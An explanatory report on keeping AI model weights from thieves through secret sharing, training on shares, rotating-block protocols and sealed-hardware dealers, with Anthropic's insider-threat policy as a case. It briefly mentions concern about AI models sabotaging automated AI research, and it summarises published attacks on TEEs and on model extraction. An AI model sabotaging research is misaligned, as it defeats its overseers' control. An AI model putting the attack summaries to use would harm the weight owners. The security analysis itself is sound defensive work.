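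Habryka's argument shows what split weights would be good for, though he wasn't writing about them. If Amazon held 82 and Google held 55, an Amazon executive could order the raid he describes and get only random numbers. The quality of Amazon's hardware and the honesty of its managers would matter much less. But if the owner reused one split worldwide and gave Amazon the first share in Virginia and the second in Frankfurt, Amazon would have both. To prevent this, the owner would have to give each company the same share everywhere or make a fresh split for each pair of hosts.

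Running the model on split weights would also be slow. If the slowdown were anywhere near what Seo and colleagues measured for a small image network, an owner with many users would consider splitting only if it seriously feared its hosts.

### Whether a provider's staff are insiders

The argument between Habryka and Karnofsky depended on the meaning of "insider". Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025 with the model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists the thieves that the security standard covers, including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and "internal employees". A footnote limits "internal employees" to "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process model weights. It excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access permanently or can request it for a limited time,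 and insiders whom a state has compromised.

Anthropic had made this change, to a footnote, only about a week earlier. Anthropic (2026) describes it as "a minor revision" in its log of policy versions, but it narrowed the policy considerably. The previous text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state, while the new text excluded any employee who could get near the weights.

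The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the company's reasons. The standard was partly a response to the danger that amateurs would use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic thought this danger would require many people to have unguarded access, which they were more likely to get through a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model past its safeguards) than through a theft. The few employees who could steal the model didn't change the risk much. The other danger was AI systems automating AI research, where Anthropic was mainly worried about sabotage by the models.

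The first reason is plausible as long as a stolen model stays with the thief. It's weaker if the thief publishes or sells the weights, since one insider is then enough to give many people unguarded access. It's also awkward to exclude engineers while covering criminal gangs. A gang that steals an engineer's password has the engineer's access, so the same controls have to stop both.

It is also unclear whether the excluded insiders include people at Amazon or Google. Karnofsky at first thought the category naturally covered anyone with authorized access, wherever they worked. Habryka thought "insiders" meant Anthropic's own people, and estimated that the broad reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, when he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky then explained that he had meant people authorized to access the weights themselves, and doubted that thousands of people at partner companies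 had that authorization. He considered a technician who can touch the servers but isn't authorized to access the weights to be still in scope, and his impression was that Anthropic was well protected against such people.

The text supports Habryka's reading of the word, because the footnote depends on the phrase "internal employees". But Anthropic also required its hosting partners to have "insider threat protections", so it hadn't overlooked their staff. Neither point shows whether those protections would stop a provider's executive.

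The current policy doesn't resolve this. Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, doesn't list the attackers it covers or define an insider, and it mentions the exclusion only in its history of changes. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. Its strongest language on insiders is in separate recommendations for the whole industry, which apply once AI can automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as AI itself. Anthropic recommends that a developer should then be able to argue that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access couldn't use its models to do much more catastrophic harm. It also says the controls should bind everyone "up to and including the company's CEO".

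Splitting leaves this problem unsolved, but Anthropic says it can't commit to these recommendations alone. Williams and Freund make the same distinction for outside attackers in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, their analysis of the February 2026 rewrite. Anthropic kept its existing security commitments but made protection against theft by states a recommendation.

If a model were split, the dispute over whether a provider's staff count as insiders would matter far less, because an Amazon executive would get one share either way. The exclusion of the owner's own staff would matter as much as before.

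### What others can rely on

Splitting benefits an owner who trusts itself but fears its hosts. The owner's engineers can still copy the model, but that is no more an objection to splitting than to locking the hosts' doors. Karnofsky made the related point that a company has selfish reasons to limit how many people have access and to vet them.

The defense is limited because the definition treats the owner as a single party with a single input, while a real owner is a company with thousands of employees and automated agents. An engineer who sells the weights betrays the owner, but the proof treats the engineer as the owner. The definition also suits secrets that mainly concern the person who holds them, like a salary. But if terrorists get a dangerous model, most of the harm falls on people outside the protocol, and the owner's self-interest may not make it cautious enough to protect them.

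So a defender can't go from "no single host can read the weights" to "no single organization can leak them". The owner is an organization too. Suppose an owner has split its model additively between two hosts that share no accounts, staff or software, and that make their own random numbers for multiplication. A buyer, a regulator or an insurer could then rely on these statements:

- Everything stored at one host, taken alone, reveals nothing about the value of any weight.
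- No employee or executive of one host can read the weights with that host's access alone.
- If one host goes bankrupt or a court seizes its machines, whoever ends up with them doesn't get the model.

They could not rely on these:

- A thief has to break into two companies. (Breaking into the owner is enough.)
- The owner's staff can't copy the model.
- No complete copy of the weights exists.
- The hosts are independent because they have different names. (Somebody has to check who administers them and whose software they run.)

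An insurer could reasonably charge less to cover theft from a host once the owner has split the model. Splitting would give it no reason to charge less for theft by the owner's employees, so it would have to look at the owner's other controls. Anthropic, for example, requires employees who need access to the weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The access then expires. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so that copying a very large file takes long enough for someone to notice. In 2025, it described these limits as preliminary.

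## The case for creating weights that no one ever holds whole

If several organizations could create the weights directly as shares, the owner would never have a complete model to leak. There would be no checkpoint to export, no splitting job to spy on and no backup to decrypt. The owner could no longer rebuild the weights alone, and a thief would have to steal shares from enough hosts to reconstruct them. Cryptographers have been able to generate keys this way since 1991. Creating a model this way is much harder, because the training itself would have to run on shares.

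### How hosts create a key that none of them knows

Suppose three hosts each generate a random number from 0 to 100 and keep it secret. Host 1 generates 12, Host 2 generates 40 and Host 3 generates 86. The key is the sum modulo 101, which is 138 − 101 = 37. No one has the key, because each host has only its own number.

This simple version needs all three hosts to use the key. Torben Pedersen's 1991 protocol for distributed key generation allows a lower threshold by making every host the dealer of its own number. With a threshold of two, it works like this:

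1. Each host picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at its secret number. Host 1 picks 12 + 5x, Host 2 picks 40 + 9x and Host 3 picks 86 + 6x.
2. Each host publishes disguised versions of its two coefficients, as in Feldman's scheme. Host 1 publishes g^12 and g^5.
3. Each host privately sends every other host one point on its line.
4. Each host checks the points it receives against the published values and complains about any that don't match. The others exclude a host that can't answer a complaint.
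5. Each host adds up its points, including the one from its own line. The total is its share of the key.

| Line | Secret number | Point for Host 1 | Point for Host 2 | Point for Host 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host 1's | 12 | 17 | 22 | 27 |
| Host 2's | 40 | 49 | 58 | 67 |
| Host 3's | 86 | 92 | 98 | 3 |
| Sum modulo 101 | 37 | 57 | 77 | 97 |

The shares 57, 77 and 97 match those a dealer produced earlier from the line 37 + 20x, but this time nobody chose the 37 or the 20, and no machine ever stored them. Anyone can still compute the matching public key by multiplying g^12, g^40 and g^86.

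In 1999, Gennaro, Jarecki, Krawczyk and Rabin found a flaw in the original protocol. Dishonest hosts that wait for the others to publish can calculate the public key with and without one of their own numbers, then get that number excluded if they prefer the result. This lets them raise the odds of a public key that ends in a zero bit, for example, from one in two to three in four. The corrected protocol requires the hosts to settle who is taking part before anyone can calculate the public key. It still assumes that someone honest chose the hosts, because an attacker who runs all three knows the secret key.

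### One training step on shares

Any random number can serve as a key, but a model with random weights produces nonsense. Training normally starts from random weights, so the hosts could create that starting point in much the same way as a key. They would then have to carry out the whole training run on shares, because assembling the model even once, at the end, would give somebody a finished copy.

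Take a model with one weight, 0.37, which it multiplies by the input. For an input of 3, the right answer is 1.41, but the model's answer is 1.11. Training corrects this in four stages:

- The forward pass computes the model's answer, 1.11.
- The loss measures how wrong the answer is, here as half the square of the error, −0.30.
- The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight. For this loss, it is the error times the input, −0.90.
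- The update moves the weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.09 to 0.46.

The model's new answer is 1.38, which is much closer to 1.41.

Two hosts can do the same on shares. The table's values are in hundredths, so the weight is 37 and the right answer is 141. All arithmetic is modulo 1,000. Both hosts may see the input and the right answer.

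| Quantity | Host A | Host B | Sum modulo 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 700 | 337 | 37 |
| Answer (weight × 3) | 100 | 11 | 111 |
| Error (answer − 141) | 959 | 11 | 970, which stands for −30 |
| Gradient (error × 3) | 877 | 33 | 910, which stands for −90 |
| A tenth of the gradient | 87 | 904 | 991, which stands for −9 |
| New weight | 613 | 433 | 46 |

Only Host A subtracts the 141. To take a tenth, Host A divides its share by ten and rounds down. Host B subtracts its share from 1,000, divides by ten, rounds down and subtracts the result from 1,000. The weight has gone from 37 to 46, and neither host has seen either number.

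The hosts could avoid exchanging messages only because this model is so simple. In a network with more layers, the forward pass uses Beaver triples and messages, just as answering a query does. The hosts then need more of both to pass the error, which is also held in shares, back through the network and compute each layer's gradient. Training takes about three large matrix multiplications per layer, compared with one for answering a query.

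Nonlinear functions are again the slowest part. Knott and colleagues' CrypTen software approximates exponentials and reciprocals with chains of multiplications and additions. Training also needs the derivative of every such function. Adam, a popular method for computing updates, divides by a square root for every weight.

Even dividing by ten can give the wrong result. If the hosts had started with 482 and 555, which also add up to 37 modulo 1,000, their shares of the gradient would have been 915 and 995. The rule for taking a tenth would have turned these into 91 and 0, so the hosts would have subtracted 91 instead of −9, making the new weight −54. For a gradient of this size, the division fails for 9% of possible shares. With 64-bit numbers, failure is very unlikely in any one division, but one step of a language model's training includes millions of them.

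In *VeilTune*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that failures spoiled about 10% of training steps with short texts and half of them with longer ones. In one test, leaving the spoiled steps in resulted in 52.7% accuracy, close to guessing, instead of 65.7%. Their solution uses the absurdly large gradients that a failure produces. The hosts check for these on shares and multiply the update by a secret bit, which is 0 if the step is bad and 1 otherwise. Neither host learns which steps the bit canceled, and training loses almost no accuracy.

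### What training on shares costs

Early systems trained image networks. *FALCON* (2020), which uses three servers, was the first private deep-learning system to handle AlexNet, which has about 60 million weights. It also handled VGG16, which has about 138 million. *CryptGPU* (Tan, Knott and colleagues, 2021) moved all the work onto graphics processors (GPUs), which made training 6 to 36 times faster than in earlier systems.

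*Leveraging Multi-Party Computation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Jiang, 2026) compared several such systems with Force, a newer design for four servers that protects the data if one of them follows the protocol but tries to learn it. Each server had one Nvidia P100, a GPU from 2016, and a fast local network connected the servers. The table gives the time in seconds for one training pass on a single image. PyTorch is standard software for ordinary training. The *FALCON* column is for a later version that runs on GPUs.

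| Network | Weights | PyTorch | Force | *FALCON* | CryptGPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 35.9 million | 0.0034 | 2.89 | 4.13 | 9.10 |
| VGG16 | 54.5 million | 0.0077 | 8.57 | 16.14 | 38.86 |
| ResNet152 | 60.2 million | 0.0683 | 22.77 | 35.78 | 53.28 |

Even Force, the fastest, took 330 to 1,100 times as long as ordinary training. The real gap is probably wider, because these tests processed one image at a time, while a GPU can process many at once in ordinary training. Accuracy was similar, with Force reaching 49.7% and PyTorch 49.6% after nine rounds of further training on AlexNet.

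The largest recent example appears to be RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model with about 355 million weights. *SecP-Tuning* (2025) reports a full fine-tuning run, which further trains every weight in the model, as a baseline for a more efficient method. The model was trained to classify short film reviews as positive or negative, using 16 examples of each. The run took 65.9 hours and generated 67 terabytes of traffic on servers with A100 GPUs and a 3-gigabit network.

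The same paper reports that a single step on longer texts of 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) takes about 11 minutes and transfers about 970 gigabytes. Those figures are inconsistent, because three servers sending at full speed would need at least 14 minutes to move that much data. The figures for the full run are more believable.

Xie and colleagues cut the same film-review task to 2.5 hours and 3.9 terabytes per server, mainly by training much less. They left RoBERTa-large unchanged and trained only an adapter, a small set of about 131,000 added weights. The resulting model was right 86.4% of the time, against 86.7% for ordinary training. When they slowed the network to resemble a long-distance connection, the run took 27.7 hours.

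The design doesn't produce a model that nobody holds, and it wasn't intended to. RoBERTa-large is public, and the hosts reveal the adapter to its owner at the end. They could keep the adapter in shares instead. Multiplying by the other 355 million weights takes no messages because those weights are public. If they were secret as well, every multiplication by them would require messages too.

This is still far from training a large model. Each step processed 32 reviews of about 17 tokens and took a minute, or about nine tokens a second. By a rough calculation, a small experimental run of 1.9 billion tokens would take more than six years at that speed and send about 90 petabytes through each server. Large language models train on trillions of tokens. More servers would shorten the time but wouldn't reduce the traffic per token.

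Training on shares also protects the weights only if the intermediate results stay in shares. Some more efficient methods, including SecP-Tuning, reveal some of these results to whoever supplies the training data. Xie and colleagues showed that this can be enough to copy the adapter. From one batch of 32 examples, an attacker who saw the model's internal values built a copy that agreed with the original on 99.2% of test inputs. An attacker who saw only the output scores reached about 94%. The second result is less alarming on the easier tasks, where a model that the data supplier trained alone agreed with the original on up to 92.2% of inputs. But on the hardest task, such a model agreed on at most 72.4%, and the copies agreed on 83% to 93%.

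Xie and colleagues' protocol keeps all these values in shares but relies on a trusted randomness dealer, who could expose the weights with the help of one host. Training inside a TEE would avoid most of the slowdown, but the TEE would hold the whole model.

### Blocks that stop fitting together

Pluralis Research, a company that develops decentralized training, avoids the slowdown of secret sharing by not using it. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage et al., 2026) describes how many participants could train and run one model together without any of them obtaining the whole model. Pluralis's reason is commercial. People who contribute expensive computing power want to be paid when customers use the model, but few customers will pay if one participant can copy it and give it away.

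Each participant holds a block of consecutive layers, computes with it in the ordinary way, and passes the result to whoever holds the next block. This is already a common way to train models too big for one machine. By itself it protects the weights poorly, because a participant can leave, rejoin under a new name, receive a different block, and repeat this until it has every block.

The design changes the blocks over time so that copies stolen at different times don't work together. Suppose the first block multiplies its input by 6 and the second multiplies the result by 10, so the model multiplies by 60. The two participants agree on a random number, say 2. The first multiplies its weight by 2 and the second divides its weight by 2, which gives 12 and 5. The model still multiplies by 60. Later they repeat this with 5, which gives 60 and 1. A thief who copied the first block at 12 and the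 second at 1 has a model that multiplies by 12 instead of 60.

In a real network, the weights where two blocks meet are matrices, V at the end of one block and U at the start of the next. The participants insert a random invertible matrix T and its inverse:

VU = (VT)(T⁻¹U).

The first participant generates T and sends it to the second. Each folds its half into its own weights, then deletes T. A thief who wants to combine blocks stolen at different times needs the product of all the matrices used in between. For Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, each T has 2,048 rows and columns, or about four million entries, which is too many to guess.

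A participant knows the latest T at its own boundaries, so it could match its block with a neighbor's from one step earlier or later. Newcomers therefore have to wait two steps before they get a block. Transformers also make theft harder because their skip connections carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output. A matrix on this path has to match the boundaries on both sides, so the thief can't repair one boundary at a time and needs every block from within three consecutive steps.

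### How many machines a thief needs

Long and colleagues estimate the thief's chances from three numbers: the fraction p of all machines that the thief controls, the number R of copies of each block, and the number S of blocks. If the system assigns places at random at every step, the chance of getting every block within a given three steps is

(1 − (1 − p)^(3R))^S.

Suppose there are ten blocks with ten copies each, and the thief has 0.1% of the machines. The thief would almost certainly have a complete model within nine hours if the matrices never changed, but if the participants change them every 30 seconds, the chance over a year is less than one in a billion.

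The result depends heavily on p. A thief with 2% of the machines has about one chance in 2,700 in each three-step window, and a new window opens every 30 seconds, so the thief could expect to succeed in about a day. Long and colleagues suggest keeping 3pR below about 0.2, which with ten copies limits an attacker to about 0.7% of the machines. They also assume an honest majority, but in this example a group that was 98% honest would still be vulnerable.

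They propose two further rules that the formula leaves out. Participants would keep the same block while they stay, and those who had waited longest would get places first. Both rules would make it harder for a thief to move from block to block, but neither helps against a thief with enough machines to hold every block at once.

### What the tests found

The overhead is much smaller than that of MPC. Long and colleagues applied 10,000 rounds of random matrices to Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 0.5B. In 32-bit arithmetic, perplexity changed by less than 0.01. In 16-bit arithmetic, which is common for running models, rounding errors built up until the models were useless. Keeping a more precise copy of the weights on disk and applying the matrices to that copy solved the problem. They estimated that changing the weights every 30 seconds while running Llama would add about 3% to response time, 0.1%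 to network traffic and 10% to GPU memory use.

They also trained three sizes of GPT-2, a language model design from 2019, on 1.9 billion tokens. Training on that much text would take more than six years at the speed Xie and colleagues reached on shares. The changing matrices added 1.6% to the GPT-2 training time. The final loss was within 0.01 of that from ordinary training at every size. For the smallest model, which has 124 million weights, it was 3.27 against 3.28.

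This worked only when the matrices were orthogonal, meaning that they rotate or reflect the numbers without stretching them. Matrices that stretched even moderately did serious damage, raising the largest model's final loss from 3.16 to 4.48. The method also can't use Adam, which keeps a running average of squared gradients. Squaring loses the signs needed to convert that average when the weights change, so the team used Muon, which doesn't store squares.

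One experiment simulated a thief who had collected each layer of Llama 3.2 1B at a different time, making every boundary between layers inconsistent. The stitched model's perplexity was over 60,000, about the same as for random weights. Repairing it through further training to a perplexity of 20 took at least about 60% of the computation needed to reach that level from scratch.

The stolen layers were of some use, but not much, since a thief who can afford 60% of a training run can probably afford all of it. But the test may overstate the defense's strength, because it gave the thief only single layers. A participant that holds four layers that already fit together has fewer connections between layers to repair. The test also stopped at a perplexity of 20, so it doesn't show what it would cost to recover the original model's full quality.

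A quicker attack uses the values that pass between blocks. In the small example, if the same input, 1, goes through the model twice, the first block outputs 12 the first time and 60 the second. Dividing 60 by 12 gives the missing factor, 5. With matrices the thief needs a few thousand such pairs, but every token supplies one. Long and colleagues acknowledge that this attack would cost almost nothing compared with training. They consider it impractical because the thief has to see identical inputs at both times, and they say it is easy to prevent. That may be true during training, but once customers can use the model, anyone can send the same prompt twice. The operators would have to stop participants from recognizing their own prompts as they pass through.

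### Real pieces of the model

Unlike a share, a participant's block reveals much about the model. It consists of working layers, with random matrices folded in only where the layers meet other blocks or skip connections. The protection also weakens gradually as a thief collects blocks, whereas secret sharing has a sharp threshold. A thief with nine consecutive blocks out of ten, all from the same moment, would have most of the model and could try to train a replacement for the tenth. Long and colleagues recognize this possibility, but they tested repair on a full set of mismatched blocks, not on a matching set with one missing.

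This matters for an owner considering two or three large hosts instead of thousands of volunteers. Each host would hold half or a third of the working model.

*PC-MoE* (Zhang, Ding and Low, 2025) instead divides a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Each of eight parties keeps an eighth of the experts, along with its own copy of everything else. When a token is routed to another party's expert, the intermediate values go to that party, and the gradients later come back by the same route. Across seven benchmarks, the resulting models averaged 40.3%, compared with 40.9% for one model trained on everyone's data and 38.6% for parties training alone. Each party needed about a third of the usual memory.

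The experts made up 93% of the weights, so no party had the whole model on its own machines. But the goal was to protect the parties' training data and save memory. The parties started from an existing model, so someone had a complete copy at the beginning. The method also uses no changing matrices, so pieces from different times fit together as well as training allows.

The same question about the starting point applies to the Llama and Qwen tests, which used models that anyone can download. Only a run from random weights, like the GPT-2 experiments, could produce a model that was never in one place. Even then, anyone with the training data and code can train a similar model in the ordinary way if they can pay for it. Long and colleagues accept this and are content to publish the data and code, because they aim only to ensure that stealing the model isn't much cheaper than training it. An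 owner worried about its own staff would also have to protect the data and code, and could no longer inspect the weights for safety problems.

Somebody also has to assign the blocks and write the software. An attacker who controls the assignments can put one of their own machines on each of the ten blocks and collect a matching set in a single step, however many of the other participants are honest. An attacker who controls the software can make every participant upload its block, or save each T instead of deleting it. Training on shares has the same weakness if the model owner supplies the code for every host. Long and colleagues ran their experiments on a single machine, so they haven't yet tested how a real network would handle these attacks.

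## The case for a dealer inside sealed hardware

A dealer is a weak point because the owner's staff, or anyone using their access, can reach it. One answer is to lock everyone out, including the owner, by running the dealer inside a TEE, whose memory even the machine's administrator can't read. The dealer would decrypt the weights there, split them and send out the shares. The owner would keep only an encrypted file that it couldn't open.

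TEEs slow a language model far less than computing on shares does. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) measured the slowdown in *Confidential LLM Inference*. Throughput fell by 4–8% on Nvidia H100 GPUs. On Intel processors it usually fell by less than 10%, but by 12–24% when the work was spread across two processors. They conclude that TEEs are currently the only practical way to protect a running language model. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, leading AI labs have independently concluded that TEEs are essential for their most capable models.

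### How the TEE gets the key

The difficulty is getting the key for the encrypted weights to the right program and to nobody else. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design, the TEE and the KMS do this in six steps:

1. When the TEE starts, the hardware computes a measurement of the software in it. This is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The program creates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key, which stays in the TEE, can decrypt it.
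3. The hardware signs an attestation report that contains the measurement and the public key.
4. The KMS checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware and that the measurement matches a program it allows.
5. The KMS encrypts the weights' key with the public key from the report and sends it. The host's software carries the message but can't read it.
6. The TEE decrypts the key, then uses it to decrypt the weights.

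The signed report has to include the TEE's public key. If the KMS accepted the key and the report separately, a thief could forward a genuine TEE's report with their own public key, and the KMS would encrypt the weights' key so that the thief could decrypt it.

Linking an attestation report to the right recipient is hard. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which ties attestation to an encrypted internet connection. The researchers tested seven ways of doing this, and none stopped an attacker from showing a client a genuine TEE while the client encrypted its data for another machine. Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp was among the affected systems. A KMS that encrypts the key itself, as in step 5, should be safer than one that relies on the connection,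 as long as the private key is inside a TEE.

To run a whole model this way, the protected area has to include the GPUs. In Nvidia's design, as described in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the GPU starts in a confidential mode, the hardware encrypts the links between processor and GPU and between GPUs, and the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation checks succeed. A dealer could do without GPUs, because splitting a weight takes one random number and one subtraction.

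### Where to put the KMS

| Where the KMS runs | Main advantage | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's cloud account | The cloud service may already know how to check attestation reports | The key, to anyone who can edit its policy and to the cloud provider |
| The owner's own machine | Nobody can change the policy through the cloud account | The machine, its network connection and the owner's own code for checking reports |
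| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves | The key, to any flaw in the TEE or its program |

A KMS in the cloud account suits an owner that trusts its provider, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a provider with physical and network access to the KMS could bypass the policy. The KMS therefore can't be relied on to protect the weights from a provider that is also the host. Moving the KMS to the owner's machine removes the provider's access to it but leaves the owner's administrators in control of the key. Only a KMS inside the TEE can keep the weights from the owner.

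It is also the hardest to build. Some current TEEs have no permanent storage, so the KMS would have to stay switched on and keep the key in encrypted memory. If the power failed and no other TEE had the key, the encrypted weights would be useless.

RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, accepts this risk for the most dangerous models. It defines five security levels. Level four is meant to stop most operations by leading state-sponsored hacking groups, and level five even the top-priority operations of the most capable states. At both levels, RAND requires a key that the TEE generates and that exists nowhere else. The TEE must resist physical attacks and run only prespecified, audited and signed code, which may output only the model's answers. Level five adds an "irrecoverable key policy", which rules out any backup way to retrieve the key. RAND considered level five out of reach in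 2024.

A sealed dealer would break the rule on outputs because it has to send out shares, and two shares together reveal the weights. The rule would need an exception that lets the dealer send each share to only one named host.

### Keeping the weights from the owner

None of this helps if the owner still has the plaintext weights from training. Pattern Labs and Anthropic briefly describe two ways to address this.

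The owner could train the model on hardened but otherwise ordinary machines, encrypt it for the TEE and immediately destroy the plaintext. This fits existing training systems, but their paper calls it "best-effort". The plaintext exists throughout training, and any copy someone makes before the deletion survives it. Attestation doesn't solve this, because a TEE can prove which program it is running but not that no copy exists elsewhere. The owner also has to actually delete the plaintext, and owners have reasons to keep it.

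Alternatively, the owner could train the model and prepare it for release inside TEEs. The weights would begin as random numbers in sealed memory and leave it only in encrypted form. Engineers could still test and adjust the model, but only through approved programs.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for RAND's level five, gives an idea of what that would be like. Training, fine-tuning and running the model would all take place in "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single building. Every program would need to be tested and signed before it could run there. Many researchers now work by typing commands and looking at the results, and they couldn't do that in an enclave.

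The draft also lists gaps in current hardware. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs rely on a TEE in the main processor to isolate their memory. Current chips can't prevent composition attacks, in which someone combines permitted operations to leak data. For example, one approved program might copy a layer's weights into a temporary buffer, and another might send out the buffer's contents. Thiergart and colleagues suggest having the chip's firmware enforce an approved order of operations, or merging operations into larger ones that reviewers have checked as a whole. They aim to make level five possible by 2028 or 2029.

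### How a TEE could split the weights

A sealed dealer would work much like the ordinary one. With the weight 37, it would go like this:

1. Host A and Host B each create a pair of keys and give the dealer program their public keys.
2. The dealer decrypts the weight, 37, inside the TEE.
3. It splits 37 into the shares 82 and 55.
4. It encrypts 82 for Host A and 55 for Host B, and sends them.
5. It erases all three numbers and shuts down.

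The hosts could learn more about this dealer than about an ordinary one, because an attestation report would identify the program that made their shares. They could read its source code and check that it draws fresh random numbers and saves nothing. If the report also included a fingerprint of the encrypted model, they could confirm that their shares came from the right model, which they can't do with verifiable secret sharing.

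The public keys in step 1 need as much protection as the weights. If an operator can type them in when the program starts, an insider can enter two keys of their own, and the program would then work as designed and send both shares to the insider. To prevent this, the developers could build the hosts' public keys into the program, so that changing them changes the measurement.

No published system appears to split a large model's weights this way, although most of the parts exist. The first version of Otak used TEEs to deal random masks to two hosts, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design delivers a whole model to a single TEE. The splitting code would be simple, but getting several organizations to agree on the program, the recipients and the building that houses the machine would be harder.

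### Who controls the program

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's server TEE, notes that the technology protects the environment, "not the program running inside it". If the dealer program has a line that sends 37 to a third address, the hardware will still protect that program and sign an accurate report about it. Relying on a sealed dealer therefore still requires trusting the people who write, build and approve its code.

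Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting every party audit the source code. But the party that compiles the code could add something after the audit. A reproducible build, which always turns the same source code into exactly the same file, lets the other parties check for this. Suppose the owner publishes a dealer program whose fingerprint is 9c4e, and each host compiles the audited source on its own machines. If a host's compiled file has the fingerprint 71b0, the owner's file doesn't match the source, and the host can refuse its share.

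Every stage has to be reproducible, including the compiled program, the package that holds it and the final image that the TEE loads. Where that isn't possible, analysts can use special tools to compare the finished file with the source. The program should also include as little outside code as possible, since a flaw in any library could expose the weights. A dealer is well suited to this scrutiny because it doesn't need the large software libraries that run a model.

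Reproducible builds show that everyone has the same program, but the KMS still needs a list of approved programs. An administrator who can add to that list can approve a program that leaks. Old entries are dangerous too, because a thief can start a retired version with a known flaw, and a KMS that still accepts it will release the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. The developers could make the list permanent, but then they couldn't repair a bug in the dealer. A better rule would require the owner, both hosts and an outside auditor to sign every change.

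Thiergart and colleagues call for dual authorization within the model owner's organization, which requires two people to approve sensitive operations on a protected model or its keys. A thief would then need two insiders instead of one.

### Attacks on the hardware

Even if the program is perfect, people at the site housing the machine may be able to tamper with its hardware. Several recent attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

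Current server TEEs encrypt everything they write to memory, but they do so deterministically. As *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, the same data at the same address produces the same encrypted text until the encryption key changes. An observer who cannot decrypt a value can therefore still recognize when it reappears there.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, first disclosed in 2025, that uses this weakness to steal the key behind Intel's attestation reports. When Intel's software signs something, it first fills a small table with numbers, then looks up entries in an order that depends on the secret key. The interposer records the encrypted form of each entry as the software writes it. When the same encrypted text appears during a lookup, the attacker knows which entry the software read, and so learns a few bits of the key. Observing one signature was enough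 to recover the key. Earlier work estimated that such equipment cost about $170,000, but the team built theirs for under $1,000, mostly from secondhand parts.

With the stolen key, they could sign a report for any program on a machine with no protection. They also passed Nvidia's attestation checks by presenting a report from a GPU in a different computer. In attested key release, a KMS that received such a report would follow its steps correctly and send the weights' key to the thief. The thief wouldn't have to touch the dealer's machine, because a signing key from any Intel server of an accepted type would work. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting reports only from individual processors in places known to be secure.

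Other interposers change what is in memory. Battering RAM, which KU Leuven announced in 2025, uses a module costing less than 50 euros to make different addresses lead to the same physical memory. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a board that takes minutes to install and makes the memory discard new data without alerting the processor. The old data stays in place and still decrypts properly, so a dealer that overwrote 37 with zeros might fail to erase it. On Intel's TEE, the team used discarded writes to switch a protected virtual machine into debug mode and to forge attestation reports.

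Chuang and colleagues report that Intel and AMD consider physical attacks like these outside their guarantees. Intel says a software update can't change how its current processors encrypt memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* assumes that whoever houses the machine won't tap the memory, disturb the voltage or open the chip. That company usually also runs the software that controls the virtual machines, which the design treats as fully untrusted. Research designs often exclude physical attacks too. *PAL*M* (2026), a system for proving facts about AI models with TEEs, excludes both interposers and swapped GPUs.

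So the guarantee doesn't cover the data-center raid that Habryka imagined. It also falls short of RAND's level four, which requires protection against physical attacks. *TEE Anchor* rightly notes that guarded data centers are harder to attack, but guards don't keep out the technicians who work there.

Some attacks need no physical access. On AMD servers, a security processor sets up the table that records which virtual machine owns each piece of memory. *Mior* (2026) redirects that processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. The startup checks pass, but the protections are never set up, and whoever controls the host's software can read the protected memory or forge valid reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) uses software alone to extract the root secret behind the attestation keys of an older AMD server processor. These attacks are more troubling for the vendors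 than physical ones because AMD's design is supposed to stop a hostile host operator.

A dealer is easier to defend than a TEE that serves customers day and night, because it has to run only once per release. Representatives of the owner, the hosts and an auditor could inspect the machine for interposers, watch it run and destroy the memory modules afterwards. The dealer might also run on special hardware. In a November 2026 press release on TechPowerUp, *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, AMD announced chips designed to resist sophisticated physical attacks. These chips are meant for devices outside data centers, not for running large models, but a dealer could process the weights a few at a time.

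### What splitting adds to a TEE

If every TEE worked perfectly, the owner would have little reason to split the model. The owner could run the whole model inside a TEE at each host and lose only a few percent of its speed.

Splitting the model becomes useful when a TEE fails. The table compares two setups. In the first, each host runs the whole model in a TEE. In the second, a sealed dealer splits the model, and each host keeps one share in a TEE.

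| What the thief breaks | Whole model at each host | One share at each host |
|---|---|---|
| One host's TEE | The weight, 37 | One share, 82 or 55 |
| Both hosts' TEEs | The weight, 37 | Both shares, and so 37 |
| The dealer's TEE during splitting | There is no dealer | The weight, 37 |

Secret Network, a blockchain system for confidential contracts, shows why the top row matters. It gave every participating machine the same master key and relied on TEEs to hide it. Chuang and colleagues broke into the TEE on one machine and obtained the key for the whole network. If each machine had held only a share of the key, they would have had to break into more machines.

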